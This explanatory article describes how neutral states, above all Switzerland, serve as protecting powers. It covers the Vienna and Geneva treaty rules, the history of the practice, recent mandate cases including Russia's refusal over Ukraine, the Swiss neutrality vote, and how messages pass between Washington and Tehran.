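# Neutral states as protecting powers: how Switzerland and others carry messages between enemies

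## What a protecting power is

A protecting power is a state that looks after another state's interests in a country where that other state has no diplomatic mission. Governments mostly use one when they break off diplomatic relations. Each side then closes its embassy and sends the other's diplomats home, usually in the middle of a crisis, when each most needs to know what the other intends. Citizens, some of them in prison, stay behind, along with buildings and archives. The two governments also still need to communicate, at least to warn each other what would lead them to use force.

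A protecting power is a third state, tolerated by both sides, that takes over some of the work two governments can no longer do directly. Much of it is routine consular work, such as handling passports and visiting prisoners. In some cases the protecting power also carries messages between the two governments.

### Who is who: Switzerland, the United States and Iran

President Jimmy Carter cut off relations with Iran in April 1980, five months into the hostage crisis at the US embassy in Tehran. Switzerland began representing American interests there the following month. The U.S. Department of State's *7 FAM 1020 Authorities* (2006) dates the agreement to 7 May, while Klaus Larres of the University of North Carolina gives 21 May in Snopes' *Here's How Countries in Conflict, Like Iran and the US, Still Talk* (2020). Switzerland is the protecting power, the United States is the protected state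 and Iran is the host state. Switzerland's mandate is the agreed set of tasks it performs.

These roles apply only within one territory. In Washington, the United States is the host state, Iran is the protected state, and Pakistan, which Iran chose, is the protecting power. So Switzerland has a mandate only from the United States. According to Larres, messages pass through either the Swiss embassy in Tehran or the Pakistani embassy in Washington.

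The treaties use "sending State" for the protected state and "receiving State" for the host. The U.S. Department of State's manual chapter *Protection of Foreign Interests and Third Country Protecting Power* (2006) uses "protected power" and "local power" instead, and describes the arrangement as Country A asking Country B to protect its interests in Country C.

The term "interests section" can also cause confusion because it covers two rather different kinds of office. Both serve the protected state and formally belong to the protecting power's embassy, but only one kind is run by the protecting power in practice. The Swiss-run section in Tehran is of this kind. It handles all American consular business in Iran, from passport applications to help for detained citizens, according to *Switzerland represents US interests in Iran since 1980*, published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign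 Affairs (FDFA). Its staff do not become American officials. They report to the Swiss government and take instructions only from it, as the U.S. Department of State's *Representation of Interests of the United States by Third Powers* (2006) makes clear.

Elsewhere the protected state's own diplomats run the interests section under another country's legal cover. Britain and its protecting powers devised this arrangement in 1965, when nine African states broke off relations with London over Rhodesia's unilateral declaration of independence. The protecting power declared the British diplomats members of its own embassy, so they kept their immunity and could stay. The practice spread after the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. A state that keeps its own diplomats in an interests section can continue some direct contact, though the U.S. Department of State describes the business they can do as limited.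 In Tehran there are no American diplomats, so Swiss diplomats have to pass on any message sent through the embassy.

### The Vienna Convention: Articles 45 and 46

The general law on the subject is in the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961). Article 45 applies when two states break off relations, or when one recalls its mission, even temporarily. It has three parts:

- The host state must respect and protect the premises of the closed mission, with its property and archives, even in armed conflict. This duty does not depend on anyone having appointed a protecting power.
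- The departing state may hand custody of the premises, property and archives to a third state acceptable to the host.
- The departing state may also ask a third state to protect its own interests and those of its citizens, again only if the host accepts the choice.

Article 46 approaches the same relationship from the protecting power's side, and is a little wider. It lets a state take on the "temporary protection" of another's interests at that other state's request, provided the host has consented beforehand. No rupture has to come first; it is enough that the requesting state has no representation in the host country. (Here "sending State" means the protecting power, which makes the two articles awkward to read side by side.)

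Either way, the host state can veto the arrangement. Swissinfo reported that Switzerland and the United States signed an agreement for Switzerland to represent US interests in Venezuela, but it was then left pending approval from Nicolás Maduro's government.

Other articles of the Convention also apply to protecting powers, although they do not mention them. Article 27 requires a host state to permit and protect an embassy's free communication with its own government, including messages in cipher, and forbids the host to open or detain the diplomatic bag. Article 41 requires an embassy to conduct official business through the host's foreign ministry unless the two states agree on another ministry. A protecting power's embassy has these rights and duties because it is an ordinary embassy of a state that still has relations with the host. Swiss immunity therefore protects a message from Washington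 that reaches Tehran in Swiss correspondence, even though the United States has no mission there that could claim immunity itself.

### The Geneva Conventions and Protocol I

A separate body of law covers war. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 give protecting powers the job of watching how each side treats the enemy nationals in its hands. The main provisions are Articles 8, 10 and 11 of the first three conventions and Articles 9, 11 and 12 of the fourth, which protects civilians.

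Article 8 of the *Geneva Convention Relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War* (1949) requires warring states to apply the convention with the co-operation and under the scrutiny of protecting powers. A protecting power may appoint delegates from among its own nationals or those of other neutral states, but the state where they will work must approve them. The delegates may not exceed their mission under the convention and must take account of that state's security needs. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's entry *Protecting powers* lists their tasks, which include visiting detainees, assessing their living conditions, supervising relief supplies and checking that trials are fair, especially when a death sentence is possible.

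Some of this work is carrying information between enemies. Article 23 requires a state that holds prisoners to tell the other side, through the protecting powers, where the camps are. Article 11 also requires protecting powers to lend their good offices to settle disagreements between the warring states about how to apply or interpret the convention. They may propose a meeting of representatives, possibly on neutral territory, and the parties "shall be bound to give effect" to such proposals. This obligation covers disputes about the treatment of protected persons, but not ceasefire offers or threats of retaliation.

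Article 10 deals with the case where no protecting power exists. In the Second World War about seventy per cent of prisoners of war lost theirs, because their governments had ceased to exist or other states disputed their legitimacy. The 1949 text lays down a fallback:

1. States may agree at any time to give the protecting power's duties to an impartial organisation.
2. If prisoners still have no protection, the state holding them must ask a neutral state or such an organisation to step in.
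3. If that fails, it must request or accept the services of a humanitarian body such as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation that assists victims of war. That body takes on only the humanitarian functions.

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which the ICRC reprints in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), was meant to speed up appointments. Article 2 defines a protecting power as a state that one party to the conflict has designated, that the adverse party has accepted, and that has agreed to serve. Article 5 obliges each side to designate a protecting power without delay. If this does not happen, the ICRC must offer to help. It may ask one side to list at least five states it would accept as its own protecting power, and ask the other to list at least five it would accept as the first side's protecting power.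 Both lists are due within two weeks, and the ICRC then approaches any state that appears on both. Enemies that do not recognise each other can therefore agree on a protecting power without communicating directly.

If the lists don't yield a protecting power, the parties "shall accept" an offer from the ICRC or a similar organisation to act as a substitute. But Article 5 also makes the substitute's work subject to the parties' consent, so a government can still avoid scrutiny. According to the ICRC's online casebook, states have not used the wartime procedure in recent years and have come to recognise the ICRC as the substitute.

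Article 5 also separates the wartime appointment from the diplomatic one. A mandate under the rules of diplomatic relations does not prevent states from designating a protecting power under the Geneva rules, which implies that a diplomatic mandate does not automatically create a Geneva one. A state that has a Swiss interests section in its enemy's capital when war begins can therefore still lack a protecting power in the Geneva sense. If a diplomatic mandate ends, no treaty appoints anyone to carry the governments' political messages. The ICRC can act as a substitute under the Geneva rules, but it takes over only humanitarian functions.

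### Where the messages come in

None of these articles gives a protecting power the general task of carrying political messages. The wording of the Vienna Convention even leaves some doubt about whether this task is part of the role. Article 3 lists "representing" the sending state, "protecting" its interests and "negotiating" with the host government as separate functions of a normal embassy, but Articles 45 and 46 use only the language of protection. A strict reader could conclude that a protecting power may visit prisoners and guard a building but may not deliver an ultimatum.

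States have read the Convention less strictly than that and rely on agreement. According to the FDFA's *Good offices* (2026), a protecting power may agree with the protected state to take on tasks such as acting as "a channel of diplomatic communication", with the consent of everyone involved. The U.S. Department of State similarly expects a bilateral agreement to specify whether representation is full or limited and which services it includes. It also allows for informal good offices without formal representation, for which the host's tacit acquiescence can be enough.

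A mandate may cover only some of these tasks. Switzerland's mandate for Iran in Canada, for example, excludes consular services. Because the message channel rests on consent, the treaties set no standard for it. They do not require the host government to receive a message, and they set no deadline for delivery. They also do not specify whether the protecting power must pass on the exact text or may paraphrase it.

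A state that carries a message is a courier, whether or not it holds a mandate, and delivers what one government wants the other to hear. A mediator works on the content and proposes or shapes the terms of a settlement. Swiss diplomats mediated in Mozambique after the government and the opposition asked for their help in 2016, and the two sides signed a peace agreement in August 2019. What the Swiss call facilitation falls between these roles. A facilitator brings the parties together to talk but does not join the discussion. In the narrow sense, "good offices" means this limited help, enough to let two disputing states communicate or meet. The Swiss government also uses the phrase for mediation, conference hosting and protecting-power mandates, so a Swiss offer of "good offices" could mean any of these services.

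A hotline is a standing direct link between two governments, such as the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. It is faster than any courier, and no intermediary can garble or leak the messages. But both governments must be willing to build, maintain and answer it. Two states that refuse all official contact may find a neutral embassy easier to accept, since neither has to deal with the other directly.

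### From the Franco-Prussian War to eight mandates

The modern practice began with the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71. Switzerland looked after the interests of Bavaria and Baden in France, and the United States did the same for the North German Confederation. The American minister in Paris, Elihu Washburne, arranged for some 30,000 North Germans to leave France and later had to feed about 3,000 German civilians during the siege.

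For the next half-century the United States was a favourite choice. Between 1914 and 1917 it accepted 54 mandates, and its clients included Britain and France on one side and Germany, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire on the other. When it entered the war itself, its mandates passed to smaller neutrals, chiefly the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland.

Something similar happened in the Second World War, except that by then only the Allies trusted the United States. From 1939 to 1941 the United States took on 75 mandates for Allied countries and none for the Axis. Switzerland took over this work when the United States joined the war. Swissinfo gives the usual count of 219 Swiss mandates for 35 states by 1943/44, but also reports that the Swiss archival project Dodis puts the number of countries at around 42. Switzerland represented some states without a formal mandate, which may explain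 most of the difference.

The number fell steeply after 1945 and then moved with the Cold War, between four and 24 up to 1973, when it stood at 24. In December 2018 the Swiss Federal Council, in *The Federal Council approves a report on Switzerland's good offices* (2018), counted six. By February 2026 there were eight. The FDFA's list of December 2024 comes to the same total:

| Protected state | Host state | Since |
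|---|---|---|
| Iran | Egypt | 1979 |
| United States | Iran | 1980 |
| Russia | Georgia | 2009 |
| Georgia | Russia | 2009 |
| Iran | Canada | 2019 |
| Mexico | Ecuador | 2024 |
| Ecuador | Mexico | 2024 |
| Ecuador | Venezuela | 2024 |

The number of cases is a poor measure of how much message-carrying the Swiss do, because in five of the eight the protected state's own staff do the daily work under Swiss protection. Those five are Russia in Georgia, Georgia in Russia, Mexico in Ecuador, Ecuador in Mexico, and Ecuador in Venezuela.

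### Why the great powers dropped out

The host state's veto is the main reason great powers have rarely served as protecting powers since 1945. A protecting power needs working relations with both sides, and the host state, which has just become its client's enemy, must accept it. Few great powers could meet that condition after 1945, because the main ones led or belonged to rival alliances and had a stake in most of the world's disputes. The United States accepted more than 200 mandates before 1945 and has obtained one since, while needing a protecting power of its own more than a dozen times.

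The Soviet Union, the other superpower, had little attachment to the institution. It had fought the Second World War without a protecting power, and the historians Wylie and Crossland describe it as the notable exception among states that otherwise came out of the war convinced the system was useful. Britain was probably the system's greatest supporter, but as a client that had relied on American protection as far back as the Boer War.

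That left states outside the alliances, above all Switzerland and Sweden. They had their own reasons to accept. Daniel Trachsler, a researcher at ETH Zurich, told Swissinfo that Swiss neutrality had "a bit of a bad reputation" after 1945, and Switzerland used its good offices to compensate.

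## How a mandate is agreed, refused or lost

A diplomatic mandate needs the agreement of three governments. In recent Swiss cases the steps came in roughly this order:

1. The state without an embassy asks a neutral state to represent it. (The neutral has sometimes hinted beforehand that it would accept.)
2. The neutral's government decides. In Switzerland this is the job of the Federal Council, the seven-member cabinet.
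3. Those two governments write down the tasks and sign an agreement.
4. The host state consents, and the mandate takes effect.

The host state usually answers last, so the protecting power and the state it would represent can work for months on an agreement that never takes effect. This happened to Switzerland in 2019 and 2022.

The Convention sets no time limit for a mandate and no procedure for ending one. But since a mandate needs the consent of three governments, any of them can end it by withdrawing consent. A protecting power can also disqualify itself by joining the war, as the United States did in both world wars. Some mandates become unnecessary because the two sides restore relations. This ended Switzerland's mandates between the United States and Cuba in 2015, and those between Saudi Arabia and Iran after 2023.

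### Mexico and Ecuador, 2024

On 5 April 2024 Ecuadorian armed forces entered the Mexican embassy in Quito without permission, and Mexico broke off relations. Both governments then turned to Switzerland. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland, a channel between Latin American countries at loggerheads*, Mexico asked first, and Ecuador reached a mirror agreement a few days after Mexico's. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Switzerland takes on protecting power mandate for Mexico and Ecuador* (2024), the Federal Council approved both mandates on 7 June, and Switzerland signed with Mexico on 15 June and with Ecuador on 24 June, 80 days after the break.

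The agreements leave the administrative, technical and consular work to each country's own staff, according to the FDFA. Switzerland's main task is to keep a diplomatic channel open, so the two states can maintain low-level relations without restoring full ones.

Consent was probably easier to get from Mexico and Ecuador than in most ruptures, because each government was both a protected state and a host. If Ecuador had rejected Switzerland as Mexico's representative in Quito, Mexico could have rejected Switzerland as Ecuador's. Russia and Georgia also each accepted Switzerland as the other's representative after their 2008 war.

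### Venezuela, 2019

Swiss foreign minister Ignazio Cassis proposed the Venezuelan mandate in Washington in early February 2019, in talks with Secretary of State Michael Pompeo and National Security Adviser John Bolton, according to the FDFA's statement at the signing. The United States pulled its last diplomats out of Caracas in mid-March and formally asked for Swiss protection at about the same time. The Federal Council approved the mandate, which was mainly consular, on 4 April, and Cassis signed the agreement with the American ambassador the next day.

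Only Venezuela's formal acceptance remained, and the mandate could not take effect without it, according to the FDFA's statement. On 8 May a Swiss embassy spokesperson said that this required a diplomatic note, which had not arrived, according to CNN's *Agreement to protect US interests in Venezuela still not operational* (2019). The matter was still pending when Pompeo visited Switzerland later that year. Swissinfo's *Russia rejects protecting power mandate agreed by Switzerland and Ukraine* reports that Venezuela had still not approved the mandate by August 2022.

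Venezuela did not answer the request, which blocked the mandate just as a refusal would have. The request was also awkward because Washington needed the consent of Nicolás Maduro's government, which controlled the territory but which Washington did not recognise as legitimate. Maduro would have been doing a favour for a state that denied his right to govern, and Venezuela would have received nothing comparable in return.

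Caracas probably did not object to Switzerland itself, since Maduro's government accepted it as protecting power for another country, Ecuador. Ecuador and Venezuela broke off relations after the Venezuelan presidential election of July 2024, and Ecuador asked Switzerland to represent it in Caracas. Cassis signed that agreement on 19 December 2024, according to the Swiss Security Network's *Switzerland takes on protecting power mandate for Ecuador in Venezuela* (2024), and the FDFA lists the mandate as running from that day.

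Because no mandate was in place, the State Department told Americans in Venezuela who needed emergency help to go to a US embassy or consulate in another country. Switzerland still helped to free an American from a Venezuelan prison in April 2019, according to Swissinfo's *Need a diplomatic messenger?* A neutral state can sometimes help in a single case without a mandate if the local government is willing to deal with it.

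### Russia, 2022

Ukraine broke off relations with Russia after the invasion of February 2022. In late April President Volodymyr Zelensky said he would like Switzerland to represent Ukraine in Russia. The Swiss and Ukrainian governments negotiated for two months and finished in early July. The text they negotiated is secret, but its main aim was to let Ukrainians living in Russia use consular services at the Swiss embassy in Moscow.

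The Swiss and Russian accounts of the approach to Moscow differ. According to the Swiss Federal Council's foreign policy report, *Aussenpolitischer Bericht 2022* (2023), Bern told the Russian foreign ministry about the talks soon after they began and gave it several general updates. Once there was a draft, Bern sent Moscow the main terms and asked for consent. On 10 August the FDFA's head of media, Michael Steiner, publicly confirmed that the negotiations were complete and that Russia still had to agree (European Pravda, *Switzerland Agrees to Represent Ukraine in Russia, but Moscow Hostile*, 2022).

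Russia refused the next day. Ivan Nechayev, deputy spokesman of the Russian foreign ministry, said that Switzerland had lost its neutrality by joining the sanctions and could not act as a mediator or representative. According to TASS's *Switzerland cannot represent Ukrainian interests after losing neutrality*, he added that Russia had made this clear earlier. He took Switzerland's decision to negotiate with Ukraine anyway as proof that it did not care about Russian interests. The Swiss foreign policy report does not mention a refusal and records only that Russia had not consented by the end of 2022.

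Both accounts could be true, because Switzerland could have kept Russia informed without having its agreement. If Nechayev's version is right, Switzerland spent two months drafting terms for a mandate Russia had already refused, and gave Russia a new grievance by doing so. Nechayev said Switzerland had also offered to represent Russia in Ukraine, so by his account Russia gave up protection for its own interests when it refused.

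### Neutral in whose judgement?

Swiss officials had a reasonable legal answer to the Russian complaint. In their view, economic sanctions are a matter of policy, which the government can decide for itself. The law of neutrality forbids a neutral state from giving military support to a side in a war, for example by exporting arms from state stocks. If it lets private firms export arms, it must treat all the warring sides equally. Swiss law is stricter and bars arms exports to any country involved in an international conflict. Switzerland applied these rules to Ukraine as well, so it only partly met other governments' requests to pass on Swiss-made war material.

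None of this helped in Moscow, because the Vienna Convention requires a protecting power to be acceptable to the host state, not neutral. A host can refuse a state that satisfies every rule of neutrality law and accept one that is not neutral. When CNN reported on the Venezuelan delay in 2019, the Czech Republic, a NATO member, was representing the United States in Syria. Neutrality helps to the extent that the host government believes in it or finds it convenient to believe in it.

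Russia's conduct suggests that convenience played some part in the refusal. Switzerland was already representing Russia in Georgia and Georgia in Russia (DW, *Moscow*, 2022). Russia could have withdrawn from both arrangements on the ground that Switzerland could no longer represent anyone, but it did not, and both mandates were still on the Swiss list in December 2024. Russia seems to have applied its principle only to a new mandate that would have helped Ukraine, not to the two old ones that it found useful. The sanctions may still have been the real reason, but the refusal alone is weak evidence of how Russia would have responded if Switzerland had imposed none.

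### The dispute inside Switzerland

The Federal Council condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine on the day it began, 24 February 2022, and adopted the European Union's sanctions four days later. It also adopted nearly all the later rounds. Russia put Switzerland on its list of "unfriendly" states. The decision to adopt sanctions started an argument in Switzerland about what neutrality requires, a subject that until then had interested few people apart from historians, according to Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative*.

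Cassis, who held the rotating presidency that year, tried to redefine neutrality. His colleagues overruled him on 7 September 2022, the newspaper Landbote (2022) reported, and declared that the 1993 policy remained valid because it already gave them enough room to respond to the war. The government also kept the sanctions.

Opponents thought the sanctions had broken with that doctrine. Pro Suisse, a pro-sovereignty group, and members of the right-wing Swiss People's Party launched a popular initiative, which under Swiss law puts a constitutional amendment to a national vote if enough citizens sign. The Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* summarises the text. The amendment would have:

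- defined Swiss neutrality as perpetual and armed;
- barred Switzerland from joining or cooperating with a military alliance, unless it was under attack or about to be;
- forbidden sanctions against states at war, except UN sanctions and measures to stop others using Switzerland to get around sanctions;
- required Switzerland to use its neutrality as a mediator.

The initiative therefore put the link between sanctions and good offices on the ballot. Its supporters wanted Switzerland to give up sanctions and win back trust as a go-between. The government replied that Switzerland could join sanctions and still act as a go-between, and that taking part in sanctions supported the international order on which a small country depends. Some opponents called the proposal "pro-Russian", according to New Vision's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026).

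Voters rejected the neutrality initiative on 27 September 2026. The final count was 70.1 per cent against, and every canton voted no (Le News, *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security*, 2026). Cassis said the result was not a vote against neutrality. He took it as permission to keep deciding about sanctions case by case and to cooperate with partners on security without joining an alliance (Xinhua, *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality*, 2026). Much of the Swiss press also read it as an endorsement of the government's flexible approach. According to Swissinfo's analysis, some of the opposition also came from doubts about the motives of the people behind the proposal.

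Because Switzerland is free to choose when to impose sanctions, a government that might need its help in a future crisis cannot know in advance whether Switzerland will sanction it. A constitutional ban would have removed most of that uncertainty, though Switzerland would still have applied UN sanctions. It is much harder to say whether a ban would have won over Moscow, which applied its own test so selectively.

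Other critics object to the mandates themselves. Gerhard Pfister, a Centre Party member of parliament, said in March 2026 that Swiss mediation had helped to stabilise a "murderous Iranian regime". Other members of parliament have questioned whether protecting-power mandates are still relevant, according to Swissinfo's *As Middle East conflict rages, Swiss tradition of uniting adversaries is changing* (2026). Their objections matter for the American mandate in Tehran because Switzerland is one of the three parties that can end it. Defenders of the mandate reply that an open line between enemies may help to defuse a conflict. Laurent Goetschel, director of the peace research institute Swisspeace, said the line is useful only if both Iran and the United States intend to use it.

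### Did sanctions cost Switzerland the role?

Russia's refusal is the clearest evidence that sanctions hurt Switzerland's chances of obtaining a mandate. Ukraine wanted Switzerland to represent it and the draft agreement was finished, but Russia withheld its consent and gave the Swiss sanctions as its reason. The Federal Council cited the lack of consent as an example of how difficult peace promotion had become.

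Switzerland's decision to join the Russia sanctions may also have worried the Iranian government, according to Ali Vaez, who directs work on Iran at the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation. He told Swissinfo that Tehran could fear Switzerland would freeze its money again. This is an analyst's guess at Iranian thinking, and one large transaction suggests otherwise. In 2023 the United States agreed to release $6 billion of Iranian funds for food, medicine and other humanitarian goods, and the money went through the Swiss National Bank.

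However, Switzerland has gained mandates since 2022 to represent Mexico in Ecuador, Ecuador in Mexico, and Ecuador in Venezuela. The first two are a poor test, since Switzerland had no sanctions dispute with either government. The third is a better test, because Venezuela had left an earlier Swiss mandate unanswered and was on bad terms with the West. But Switzerland had not sanctioned any of these three states over Ukraine.

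The talks in Geneva are better evidence. In February 2026 Russia and Ukraine chose the city for negotiations that included the United States, although Russia's foreign ministry had declared Switzerland no longer neutral. American and Iranian delegations met there in the same month. Thomas Greminger, a Swiss diplomat who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, took this as a sign that the main players still trust neutral Switzerland, according to Swissinfo's *Gabriel Lüchinger*.

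A government that attends talks in Geneva commits to less than one that consents to a protecting power, because it accepts a venue for a few days rather than letting foreign diplomats act for its enemy on its own soil, perhaps for decades. Russia could reasonably accept Switzerland as a host and still refuse it as a protecting power. Hosting may not even include mediation: in the American–Iranian talks, Oman mediated and Switzerland provided the rooms. Russia probably refused the Ukrainian mandate because of Swiss sanctions, and Switzerland would be a doubtful choice for any host country it had just sanctioned. But the sanctions did not end demand for Swiss services from everyone else, or even all demand from Russia.

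Competition may have damaged Switzerland's role as an intermediary more than sanctions did. In 2023 China mediated the restoration of ties between Saudi Arabia and Iran, with Oman and Iraq also involved. Switzerland had no part in it, although it was the protecting power for both sides. "China carries more weight," said Fabian Molina, a Social Democratic member of parliament. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Turkey also want a part in such negotiations. Daniel Moeckli, who heads the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, said the Swiss channel between Washington and Tehran was one of many and may have lost some of its earlier momentum, but he thought there was still considerable trust in Switzerland in the region. Switzerland would probably have lost work to China and the Gulf states even under the strictest neutrality, because those mediators offer influence or proximity.

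### What the courier gains

The Swiss foreign ministry says it is reimbursed only for its expenses in this work. Philippe Welti, a former Swiss ambassador to Iran, said Switzerland does it out of a wish to help, which he admitted might sound naive, and to remain "something of a useful unit" in the minds of other governments. He argued that third parties are sidelined when others go to war, and that in the Second World War this turned into open hostility towards Switzerland.

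Access is the most obvious return for providing good offices. A 2012 study by Daniel Trachsler of ETH Zurich listed access to people in power in Washington and the Kremlin among the benefits, as Swissinfo's *Adjusting to the changing face of conflicts* reports. In May 2019, a month after the Venezuelan agreement was signed, the Swiss president, Ueli Maurer, met Donald Trump. Pompeo's visit to Switzerland that year centred on good offices, and he and Cassis discussed Iran and the pending Venezuelan mandate, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Councillor Ignazio Cassis receives US Secretary of State Michael Pompeo*. A small state does not otherwise get that much of an American secretary of state's time. Such access also helps explain why Cassis proposed the Venezuelan mandate before anyone asked for it.

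Trachsler himself cautioned that getting a hearing does not guarantee a result. In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs of 39 per cent on Switzerland, although Swiss diplomats had represented American interests in Tehran for 45 years. Switzerland also gained little from trade with Iran. In 2020 it set up a payment channel through which companies could sell food, medicine and other humanitarian goods to Iran after submitting the contracts to Washington for approval. The channel processed six deals, and Vaez suspects that it has been dormant for years.

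There is a good case that these interests make Switzerland a better courier. Its gains depend on both governments wanting to use it again, so garbling a message or taking sides would put those gains at risk. A state with nothing to gain would also have less reason to keep an interests section running in Tehran through four decades of crises, or to put up with criticism at home for doing so.

Switzerland needs the United States much more than it needs Iran, and the same Swiss official may deal with both. In 2025 Gabriel Lüchinger, head of security at the Swiss foreign ministry, met Iran's security adviser, Ali Larijani, in Tehran and also became special envoy to the United States for the tariff dispute. An official in that position has a reason to avoid annoying Washington, and Iranian officials can see this. They may therefore discount the messages he brings, even if he has never slanted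 one.

Switzerland's dependence on larger partners has changed its policy at least once. In February 2022, the government hesitated briefly before adopting the European sanctions against Russia, which it did under international pressure, according to Swissinfo. A host state deciding whether to accept a Swiss mandate therefore has to consider whether Switzerland could resist similar pressure in the host's case.

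## How a message travels between Washington and Tehran

### From the embassy seizure to the Swiss mandate

Switzerland worked for the United States in Tehran for months before it had a formal mandate. On 4 November 1979, Iranian students occupied the US embassy and took 66 Americans hostage. The United States and Iran still had diplomatic relations, but the American diplomats could no longer do their jobs. The US government asked Raymond Probst, the Swiss ambassador in Washington, whether Switzerland would help informally for the time being. Switzerland agreed at once, as the historian Thomas Fischer recounts in *Die Schweiz als Schutzmacht*, by Wisard, Wylie and colleagues.

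Fischer gives two reasons for the American choice. Switzerland had represented the United States in Cuba since 1961, so Washington knew that Swiss diplomats could work in a hostile capital. Iran's revolutionary government also seemed likely to accept them, since it had chosen Switzerland to represent Iran in Egypt and South Africa in 1979. The Swiss ambassador in Tehran, Erik Lang, probably helped too. Widmer (2020) reports in *Wie die Schweiz zu Donald Trumps Briefträgerin wurde* that when the city's ambassadors met a few days after the seizure, Lang condemned it so sharply that some colleagues thought he had gone too far.

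When Iran decided to free 13 hostages that November, Switzerland provided a Swissair plane to fly them out, but Iran turned it down. Fischer thinks the Iranians feared that American special forces would be on board.

President Carter broke off relations on 7 April 1980. Hours before the announcement, Lang had lunch in Tehran with Iran's foreign minister, Sadegh Ghotbzadeh. Lang said he was willing to keep working, though under much harder conditions, and Ghotbzadeh said he appreciated it, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Two days later the Swiss foreign ministry confirmed that Washington had asked it to take on the mandate. Algeria had meanwhile agreed to represent Iran in Washington, the Christian Science Monitor's *Swiss asked to represent US interests in Iran* (1980) reported. In Swissinfo's *'Good officer' looks back on Tehran role*, Philippe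 Welti, Swiss ambassador in Tehran from 2004 to 2008, recalled that Iran later fell out with Algeria and chose Pakistan instead.

The FDFA's *Embassy of Switzerland* page dates the mandate from 21 May 1980, while Widmer gives 24 April. The two dates may mark different steps, such as consent and signature. The exact date made little difference to the messages, because Lang was already reporting to the State Department before the break in diplomatic relations.

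### From Washington to the Swiss embassy in Tehran

Most public knowledge of the route comes from one Wall Street Journal article, *Swiss Back Channel Helped Defuse U.S.-Iran Crisis* (Hinshaw, Parkinson and Faucon, 2020), published after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020. Its sources were largely unnamed American and Swiss officials. The Swiss foreign ministry confirmed only that messages were exchanged. Many later accounts repeat the Journal's, so their agreement with it is weak evidence that it is correct. Even Welti, who once handled such messages, could "only assume" how those of 2020 reached the Iranian foreign ministry (*Switzerland's former ambassador to Iran*, 2026).

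A message begins as a text that American officials write. Nobody has said publicly who drafts and approves these texts now. The Office of the Historian's *Message From the Department of State to the Swiss Ambassador to Iran* reproduces a formerly secret example, in numbered paragraphs, from about 18 April 1980. In it the State Department asked when Iran's new parliament would be able to deal with the hostages, and how Iran would keep parliament from setting conditions that the United States could not accept. In the last paragraph, the department expressed hope for a relationship "based on equality and mutual respect". Former Swiss ambassadors told Hinshaw and colleagues that statements on the channel are always precise, diplomatic and free of emotion.

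The Americans then give the text to the Swiss, probably at the Swiss embassy in Washington, because the American end of the secure Swiss network is there. No public account describes the hand-over in 2020. From this point on, Swiss officials can read the message.

A Swiss government network links Switzerland's embassies in Washington and Tehran with the foreign ministry in Bern. In Tehran the message comes out of an encrypted fax machine in a sealed room. Only the most senior officials have the key cards needed to use the equipment, according to Hinshaw and colleagues.

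Encryption is meant to stop outsiders from reading the messages on the way, but the Swiss can read them because they run the system at both ends. The United States and Iran could avoid this by encrypting messages to each other directly, but they would need the same algorithms, and governments dislike sharing their cipher systems. Electrospaces' *US government uses Swiss diplomatic network to communicate with Iran* (2020), a post on a blog about secure communications, gives this reluctance as a reason to use a third country's network.

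Electrospaces describes several devices the embassy could use to encrypt its faxes, made by the Swiss manufacturers Omnisec and Crypto AG, but nobody has confirmed that it uses any of them. Some of the devices sit between an ordinary fax machine and the telephone line and encrypt the signal before it leaves the building.

It is also unclear whether the foreign ministry in Bern reads and approves each message before it goes on to Tehran or just passes it along. Some officials there presumably see it, since Swiss ambassadors work for the ministry and it has to answer for anything that goes wrong.

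Transmission should take minutes, so most of the delay probably comes from the people at each end. Tehran is eight and a half hours ahead of Washington in winter, so a message sent from Washington at 4 p.m. arrives at about 12:30 a.m. Someone with a key card then has to collect it. Welti said that messages must be able to pass at any hour. In January 2020, Washington sent its first note as soon as it had confirmed Soleimani's death, and the Swiss ambassador, Markus Leitner, delivered it early on a Friday morning, when the consular office is closed.

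A case from Cuba shows more clearly how fast a message can travel and what can stop it. During the missile crisis of October 1962, the Swiss ambassador in Washington telephoned an urgent American message to his colleague in Havana over a secure line the Americans had installed. The colleague passed it to Fidel Castro and confirmed delivery within an hour, according to a Swiss diplomat's memoir that Fischer cites in Wisard and colleagues. Between 23 and 25 October, however, Bern lost contact with its Havana embassy, and no messages could get through. The Cubans had apparently disrupted telegraph traffic and cut the embassy's outside telephone line.

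Iran could presumably try the same in Tehran, although the Vienna Convention obliges it to protect an embassy's communications. The embassy may also have to close, as it did from 20 June to 6 July 2025, according to the FDFA's *Switzerland reopens its embassy in Iran* (2025). Because so few people have key cards, the absence of two or three officials might make the machine unusable.

### Delivery and reply

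The ambassador delivers political messages to the Iranian foreign ministry in person. Leitner handed the 2020 note to the foreign minister, Javad Zarif. Welti left consular cases to his staff but carried the political messages himself and did any typing they required. The work was divided differently in 1981, when Ernst Iten arrived to head the section for American interests. In *Stationen einer aussergewöhnlichen Karriere*, Iten (2023) recalls Lang telling him that everything to do with Washington would in principle go through him, but that he should consult the ambassador first on delicate matters.

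Swiss diplomats like to call themselves postmen in this role. The historian Sacha Zala objected in the Basler Zeitung (2025) that, unlike a postman, the ambassador always knows what the messages contain. An ambassador who has read a message can also answer questions about it. Mavris writes in *'Crown jewel' or diplomatic relic?* that Switzerland transmits American messages "occasionally with contextual explanation", but that it is unclear what this means in practice because the foreign ministry says almost nothing about how the mandate works.

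In one 1980 message from Tehran to Washington, *Message From the Swiss Ambassador to Iran (Lang)*, Lang sensibly labeled his own comment a "personal remark" so that his readers could tell his opinion from the news he was passing on. A covering note to a later *Message From the Swiss Ambassador to Iran (Lang)* shows that the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, had it sent to President Carter.

Messages can be written or spoken. A spokesman for Iran's mission to the United Nations thanked the Swiss for a channel "to exchange letters". Welti also mentioned oral messages, which he thought a third party could more easily change. The recipient of a spoken message has no text to check, so he depends on the ambassador's memory and choice of words.

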